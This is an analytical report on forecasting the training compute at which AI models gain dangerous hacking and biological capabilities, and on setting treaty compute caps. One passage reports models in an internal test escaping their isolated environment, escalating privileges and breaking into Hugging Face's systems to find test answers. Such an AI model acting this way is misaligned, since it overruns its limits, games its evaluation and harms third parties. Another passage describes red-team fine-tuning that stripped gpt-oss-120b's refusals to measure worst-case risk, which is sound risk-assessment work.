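| Crox's figure for 2020 to 2025 | 3 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6.3 |
| Best guess of February 2026 | 10 | 10^22 | 3 |
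| Low end of MIRI's catch-up range | 16 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

If the compute needed for a capability fell 16-fold a year, a capability that once took 10^28 FLOP would take a five-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute six years later. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that a rate measured over two years shouldn't be extrapolated to six. An analyst can avoid much of the problem by starting from a recent model, because the error then has fewer years to compound.

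### Different rates for different tasks

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which ability researchers track. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that Hernandez and Brown's result is sensitive to the test and the pass mark. If the pass mark is easy, older methods can reach it with a little more compute, so the gain from new methods looks small. If it is hard, older methods might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to new methods. Alexander gives this as the reason Cotra's source misled her. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while frontier AI was still hard, and the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

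Hernandez and Brown argued that efficiency may often improve faster before anyone has observed a capability than afterwards. Going from impossible to barely possible is an extremely large gain, which their measurements miss because they begin only once a model has succeeded. Cotra recognised such breakthroughs as a separate kind of progress that a steady growth rate doesn't describe.

The compute requirement for a dangerous capability that has only just appeared may recently have fallen much faster than an average rate implies. Converting an estimate to an earlier year is even less reliable. If a 2026 model writes working exploits after 10^26 FLOP of training, multiplying by 3^6 gives about 7 × 10^28 FLOP for 2020 methods, but those methods might not have produced the ability at any scale a developer could reach. Rates can also diverge after a capability appears, because developers improve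 what they train for. This may be why Epoch AI found no speed-up on its coding test without tools.

### Different rates at different scales

Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern language model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested increased training efficiency less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for the ones they couldn't test brought the total gain to less than a hundredfold.

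Much of the missing gain came from changes that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the design that preceded them. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about where their trend line puts notable models in 2023, gives a gain of several hundredfold. Better ways of dividing compute between model size and data, along with several smaller improvements, bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over roughly a decade may have been only 20-fold.

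The efficiency gain is then a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs C operations, the new one needs C / f(C), so no single g converts every estimate. A rate also depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

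The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. If the pattern holds, a rate measured at the frontier overstates what developers would gain under a cap far below it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three. If the company had tested the new methods at 10^25 FLOP, it might have found a factor of only 2.5. Davidson thinks the distortion is small when companies measure progress from one year to the next. It could be much larger under a treaty that moves developers from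 10^27 FLOP to 10^24.

Direct evidence at lower scales is mixed. Patel and Han, who trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, found that the gains from better data and better designs were mostly independent. Multiplying their two figures gives a 44-fold gain from 2019 to 2025, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the recent estimates for the frontier. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, which would work against the pattern Gundlach and colleagues describe.

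A result from Magic, a coding company, suggests that large gains are possible under a low cap too. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. The run used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, which puts it inside the monitored band of MIRI's draft treaty. The comparison is between base models, so it doesn't show what dangerous abilities a run of that size could produce after further training.

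### The fall in OpenAI's loss

An estimate based on loss also needs converting between years, because new methods change the scaling law. If they change its exponents, the correction grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Suppose a new method reaches the same loss as the old one at 10^20 FLOP, but its reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent 10% larger. For a target that required 10^24 FLOP with the old method, the new one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.3. For a target of 10^35 FLOP, like the one in the Direct Approach's worked example, it reduces it by a factor of 23.

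OpenAI's record of pretraining loss on its own code is the best public evidence of how fast frontier AI is advancing. If effective compute grew steadily, the loss would fall more and more slowly, but Cotra and Denain found in their analysis for METR that it began falling about seven times faster in February 2026.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that efficiency is growing seven times as fast, however. Suppose loss drops by 0.156 in a year from 0.90, roughly where OpenAI's models stood from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. With the exponents of the first published Chinchilla law, the growth in effective compute depends on the floor for this code:

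Floor of 0.3: (0.600 / 0.444)^6.5 ≈ 7-fold

Floor of 0.6: (0.300 / 0.144)^6.5 ≈ 120-fold

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor, or whether those exponents apply to its code. Larger training runs also account for part of the growth. If physical compute rose fivefold over the year, efficiency would have improved by a factor of 1.4 in one case and 24 in the other. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. An analyst would need that chart to convert anything into a legal limit, because the published chart plots loss against dates.

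The acceleration may also be a one-off. A LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing capacity it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around that time as the result of two years of research. Averaging the drop since February over the two preceding years as well gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

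This explanation fits the timing well and is a good reason not to project the recent pace forward for years. But Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Another burst could therefore arrive while a regulator is still waiting for the rate to settle before choosing a conversion.

### Ability at a fixed loss

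Even a correct forecast of loss wouldn't be enough to predict when a capability will appear, because developers get more ability out of a given loss over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this in November 2026 with 19 open reasoning models released over 18 months. He predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index of general capability from its release date and its base model's loss. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

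If it does, a Direct Approach estimate that requires a particular loss for exploit-writing will become too high even if pretraining stops improving. Post-training is probably the main reason. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match the first reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics tests. A cap can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but Anthropic has warned that one covering only pretraining would give laboratories a reason to shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

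Part of the gain comes from computation at run time, which limits on training don't cover. Reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's loss, according to OpenAI's statements in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), but it helps the model solve harder problems. Two countries with the same cap on training could therefore have systems of very different ability if one country has far more chips to run them on.

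Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one and gets much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only the small model's operations makes this look like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the method works only if somebody has already trained the teacher. Epoch AI concludes that the concept of effective compute is partly inadequate here, since distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without making new ones possible at the same scale. A compute cap meant to keep an existing dangerous ability from spreading has to account for distillation, especially if, as in MIRI's draft treaty, models trained before the cap can stay in use.

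### Freezing the conversion by treaty

A treaty that restricts research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft also does, could in principle solve the problem of changing rates. If methods stopped improving, g would be one, and an estimate of onset compute for the day the treaty took effect would stay correct. Limits on compute would help enforce the restriction on research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers who can't run large ones may overlook it. They expect limits on compute, including regulatory ones, to slow algorithmic progress substantially if most gains depend on scale.

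Even with a freeze, a drafter in 2026 who started from Cotra's figures would have to choose among rates of progress for the years before it, and the results differ by orders of magnitude. Progress also wouldn't stop on the day of signing. If gw is right about OpenAI, a laboratory can hold two years of unused improvements, which developers could apply without new research.

Inspectors would also struggle to prevent some kinds of progress. Better data was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments, and filtering web pages more carefully looks much like ordinary office work. Magic developed its methods without the 100,000 chips it associates with frontier training, so a small group that ignored the ban might still make progress. People would also keep finding better ways to use existing models.

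The restriction can be useful even if it works imperfectly. If it slowed efficiency growth from threefold a year to the 30 percent that Cotra assumed, a thousandfold fall in the compute needed for a capability would take 26 years instead of about six. Regulators would still have to lower the cap from time to time, but they would have years to measure how far it needed to fall.

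## Checking the estimates against models that have crossed danger thresholds

Since 2025, AI companies have announced that some of their models have crossed a threshold for biological or cyber danger, or that the companies can no longer show the models are below it. When outsiders know roughly how much compute such a model took to train, they can compare that amount with the estimates from biological anchors and the Direct Approach. The comparison rules out the highest estimates for hacking, but an analyst can reconcile many of the others with the training compute of these models.

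### The declared crossings

Some announcements are precautions, while others report an ability that testers saw. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. Less than four weeks later, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the released model, GPT-6 Astra, "meets our Critical threshold". Only the September finding gives an upper bound on onset compute, because the August statement was a precaution.

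The table lists the main declarations, with one failed test for comparison. CB-1 is Anthropic's label for its threshold on known chemical and biological weapons. "Undisclosed" means the developer has not published the training compute.

| Date | Model | Capability | Finding | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Help with biological weapons | "could no longer confidently rule out" | Precaution | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
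| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Biology, High level | "treated as" High | Precaution | Undisclosed |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Biology and hacking, High level | "did not reach High capability" | Failed test | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking | Reached Google's alert threshold, but not its critical level | Early warning | Undisclosed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits by itself | Seen in tests | Undisclosed |
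| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 | "treat the model as having" it | Precaution | Undisclosed |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking, High level | Assessed at High | Company's judgement | Undisclosed |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | "judge that the model has" it | Company's judgement | Undisclosed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking, Critical level | "meets our Critical threshold" | Company's finding after tests | Nearly 10^27 |

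The Gemini entry comes from ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which tracks changes in Google's document. The Mythos Preview entry comes from *Section 3*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks.

Of the models that crossed or might have crossed a threshold, only two have a compute figure. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the *New York Times*. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^27 operations in about 117 days, so the two reports are compatible.

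The estimate for Opus 4 is much less certain. Epoch AI based it on comparisons with earlier Claude models, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP was probable. Its newer table of models has no compute estimate for Opus 4. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if it expects them to be accurate within a factor of three, "likely" for a factor of ten and "speculative" for a factor of 30.

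Mythos Preview could greatly lower the bound for hacking. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Outsiders don't know whether Mythos Preview was one of them, but if it was, a tenth of Astra's compute was enough to find and exploit unknown flaws.

### How much evidence stands behind each finding

The evidence for hacking is more convincing because models have broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes how the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves more privileges and moved from system to system to find answers to the test. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so at least one other model could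 already do much of this.

These abilities also built up over several years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks just over 10 percent of the time in early 2024 and 50 percent by the end of 2025. The abilities may not need separate training either. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for hacking and attributes any skill it has to general progress.

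The evidence on biological weapons mostly concerns written plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that Opus 4's test results led the company to protect the model as a precaution. In one set of trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures.

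The evidence that such help carries over to a laboratory is weaker. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. But a trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed a series of laboratory steps. Anthropic's laboratory trial in 2024 also found no benefit, though it had only eight participants and they did surprisingly well even without the model.

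Anthropic's wording has since become firmer. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but judged that Mythos 5.1 does have them. This is the strongest finding on biology in the table, but Mythos 5.1's training compute is undisclosed. There is therefore no compute figure for any model shown to have crossed a biological weapons threshold.

A declaration also depends on how cautious the company is. OpenAI judged that o3, released in April 2025, was below its High level for biology. A month later, Anthropic could not rule out danger from Opus 4, which scores lower than o3 on Epoch AI's index of general capability (143.1 against 147.1). The two models may differ more in biology than they do overall, and the companies' thresholds aren't identical. But an analyst who treated Opus 4 as the point where danger begins would partly be measuring Anthropic's caution. SecureBio's *Preparing for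 the “Bio Mythos” Moment* expects this problem to persist, because help with biology is likely to increase gradually, whereas the threshold for hacking was comparatively well defined.

### Making a small open model as dangerous as possible

Models that anyone can download give the best evidence about how dangerous a model trained with relatively little compute can be. Their developers often publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate the training compute, and attackers can train them further. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120b used 4.9 × 10^24, and labels both figures "confident".

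Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can't train such a model from scratch but has skilled engineers and at least $1 million of computing time. At the price MIRI gives, $1 million buys about 10^24 FLOP, ten times what MIRI's draft treaty allows for further training an existing model.

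They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model still answered hard science questions about as well as before. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for the model to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

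The training helped in biology, where the model overtook human experts on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat but still did worse than them at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

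Gpt-oss-120b hardly improved at hacking. On simulated network attacks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

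OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

This is unusually good evidence that 5 × 10^24 FLOP was not enough for either capability with the methods of August 2025, because a leading laboratory was trying to produce both. That figure still isn't a firm lower bound, because the training data contained no real examples of previously unknown flaws, the tools were simple, and Wallace and colleagues did no further pretraining. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology from the original data, but this probably mattered little, since o4-mini had about twice as much biological data and did no better on the biology tests.

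The result is weaker evidence about DeepSeek-R1, which Wallace and colleagues tested without hostile training. It also goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a failure at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025 is evidence against an onset below about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2026. If it falls tenfold, that bound is 5 × 10^23, half the level at which MIRI's ban begins. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually reach the High level.

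### How soon open models catch up

The table below uses release dates and scores from Epoch AI to estimate roughly how long open models take to match a frontier model. It pairs three frontier models with open models that scored about the same on the general index. Other open models may have reached those scores sooner, so the delays are upper limits.

| Frontier model | Score | Compute (FLOP) | Open model | Score | Compute (FLOP) | Delay |
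|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Qwen3-235B | 145.0 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2 months |
| Grok 4 | 147.1 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 8 months |

The open models used between a seventh and a ninetieth of the compute, but all three frontier figures are speculative, so the true ratios could be quite different. Grok 4 also makes the savings look too large, because xAI got comparatively little from its compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model but was not judged markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

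If hacking ability spreads the same way, an open model trained on 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP might match GPT-6 Astra by the summer of 2027. But the general index may not predict any single skill well. The original gpt-oss-120b scores 6.5 points below o3 on the index, yet after further training it did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Distillation from larger models may also partly explain why the open models needed less compute.

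### The estimates beside the record

The best comparison for the estimates is the training compute needed to reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached it with nearly 10^27 FLOP. gpt-oss-120b failed to reach even the lower High level, which suggests that about 10^24 FLOP was too little, allowing for a year of better methods. That leaves a range of three orders of magnitude, with a fairly certain upper end and an uncertain lower one.

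The table converts five retargeted estimates to 2026, using two of the possible rates of algorithmic progress. It converts the first three from 2020 and the two based on the Direct Approach from 2022.

| Estimate | Original (FLOP) | 2026, threefold a year | 2026, tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, nine-hour horizon | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Model a thousandth of that size, 32-second horizon | 8 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 |
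| Ten years of professional training, times a thousand | 7 × 10^25 | 10^23 | 7 × 10^19 |
| Passing for human over 2,000 tokens, first published law | 2.5 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Passing for human over 2,000 tokens, corrected law | 5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 |

The brain-sized model gives too high an estimate of onset compute for hacking, since GPT-6 Astra crossed that threshold with about 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the estimate is about 300,000 times Astra's compute, and even if they became ten times as efficient each year, it is 200 times as much. For the estimate to match Astra's compute, algorithms would have had to become 24 times as efficient every year for six years. The estimate may still be correct as an upper bound.

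If efficiency grew threefold a year, the estimate for the model a thousandth of the size is at the lower edge of the range. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the estimated onset in 2025 is about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The failure of gpt-oss-120b, which used 600 times as much compute, is strong evidence against that estimate for a general model. A specialised system like AlphaStar might still succeed with far less compute than gpt-oss-120b used, but OpenAI didn't test one.

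Counting only professional training gives the lowest estimates, which are hard to test. If they cover the whole training run, gpt-oss-120b is evidence against them too, since 7 × 10^25 FLOP falls to 3 × 10^23 in 2025 even at the slower rate. If they cover only the extra training of an existing model, an analyst has to compare them with the compute developers use for further training in hacking, which developers rarely publish.

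Both versions of the 2,000-token estimate are below Astra's compute. Three of their four converted values fall inside the range, and the fourth, 5 × 10^22, is probably too low.

For biological weapons, the 2,000-token estimate under the first published law is 9 × 10^26 FLOP when converted to 2025 at the threefold rate. This is six times Epoch AI's figure for Opus 4. If Opus 4 had clearly crossed Anthropic's threshold, that would be evidence against the estimate, though a factor of six is well within the uncertainty of such a speculative figure. But Anthropic's finding was a precaution, made because it could not rule the danger out, so the estimate could be right and Opus 4 could have been below the threshold.

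The models tested so far fall short of replacing a research staff. Anthropic found Mythos 5 well below its human engineers, and Opus 5 is not close to replacing them either. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues placed existing frontier models solidly below OpenAI's High level for AI research, which requires only a capable assistant. Several of those models had probably been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for the thousandfold smaller model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, is therefore almost certainly too low for this capability. The estimate for the brain-sized model could still be right, as could any other estimate above the compute of the models that fell short.

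### Estimates that fit because someone chose the inputs

Some estimates agree with the record for hacking, but this is weak support for their methods because an analyst can choose the inputs after seeing the answer. With the first published scaling law and a threefold yearly gain, any required length between about 830 and 2,400 tokens gives an onset between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP in 2026. The only reason to prefer 2,000 tokens for exploit-writing is that it produces a believable result. Epoch AI's median guess of 21,000 tokens for transformative AI gives about 10^33 FLOP, which Astra rules out for hacking.

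Biological anchors leave even more room to choose assumptions that put the estimate in the range. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, a model a thousandth of the brain-based size falls in the range with any horizon from about half a minute to nearly eight hours, and a model a tenth of the brain-based size falls in it with any horizon from one to seven seconds. An analyst can offset a longer horizon by choosing a smaller model, or lower the estimate by assuming faster algorithmic progress.

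With so many possible combinations, matching one observation can't show which inputs are right, and it gives little guidance about the next capability. Two analysts might both match Astra, one with a thousandth-sized model and a horizon of an hour, the other with a tenth-sized model and a horizon of two seconds. If the next capability needs a model ten times larger with no change in horizon, they agree that compute rises 63-fold. But they have no shared way to decide how much larger the model must be, and they can't work it out from Astra's result.

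The compute figures can also be circular. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its test scores, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It checked the method on models whose compute was known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for a rough list, but an analyst can't use the inferred figures to test whether compute predicts ability, because Epoch AI assumed that it does when inferring them.

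Epoch AI's other estimates can also conflict. It estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in its 2025 list and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10^25 in a later table, but it has also concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, forecasters would fix their predictions before anyone trains the model used to test them. Each would state the model size, the horizon or required length of text, the rate of algorithmic progress and the range of compute in which they expect the capability to appear. They would also define the capability fully in advance, because otherwise a company's later definition could determine which forecast counts as correct.

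The capability must be one that no model has reached. Good candidates are replacing a research staff and reaching CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-2, although it called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Someone also has to decide when a capability has arrived. MCNAIR's independent review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends mostly on people judging the model's strategic advice and scientific ideas. If the forecasters or the developer chose those judges after seeing the results, they could sway the outcome. For a forecast about hacking, counting working exploits against a fixed list of programs would require much less judgement.

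The forecasts should also be compared with a simple rule, such as predicting that the capability will first appear in a training run between one and ten times as large as the largest so far. If a compute model is no more accurate than this rule, it adds no predictive value beyond the trend.

Some results would not show which forecast is closer. Suppose one forecaster expects a model to replace a research staff at 10^28 FLOP of training compute and another expects 10^32. If a model trained with 10^28 FLOP succeeds, the higher forecast is wrong. If models trained with 10^27 FLOP keep failing, their failures fit both forecasts. Measuring the compute at which the capability appears requires testing models on both sides of the threshold, so a laboratory would have to train models of several sizes with the same methods and give each the same tools and effort.

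Outsiders can't check the estimates against frontier models while the models' training compute is undisclosed, but the developers can. Before starting its next large training run, a developer could give an auditor its planned compute, the forecasts and the tests that will be used to check them. The auditor could publish all three after the results are available.
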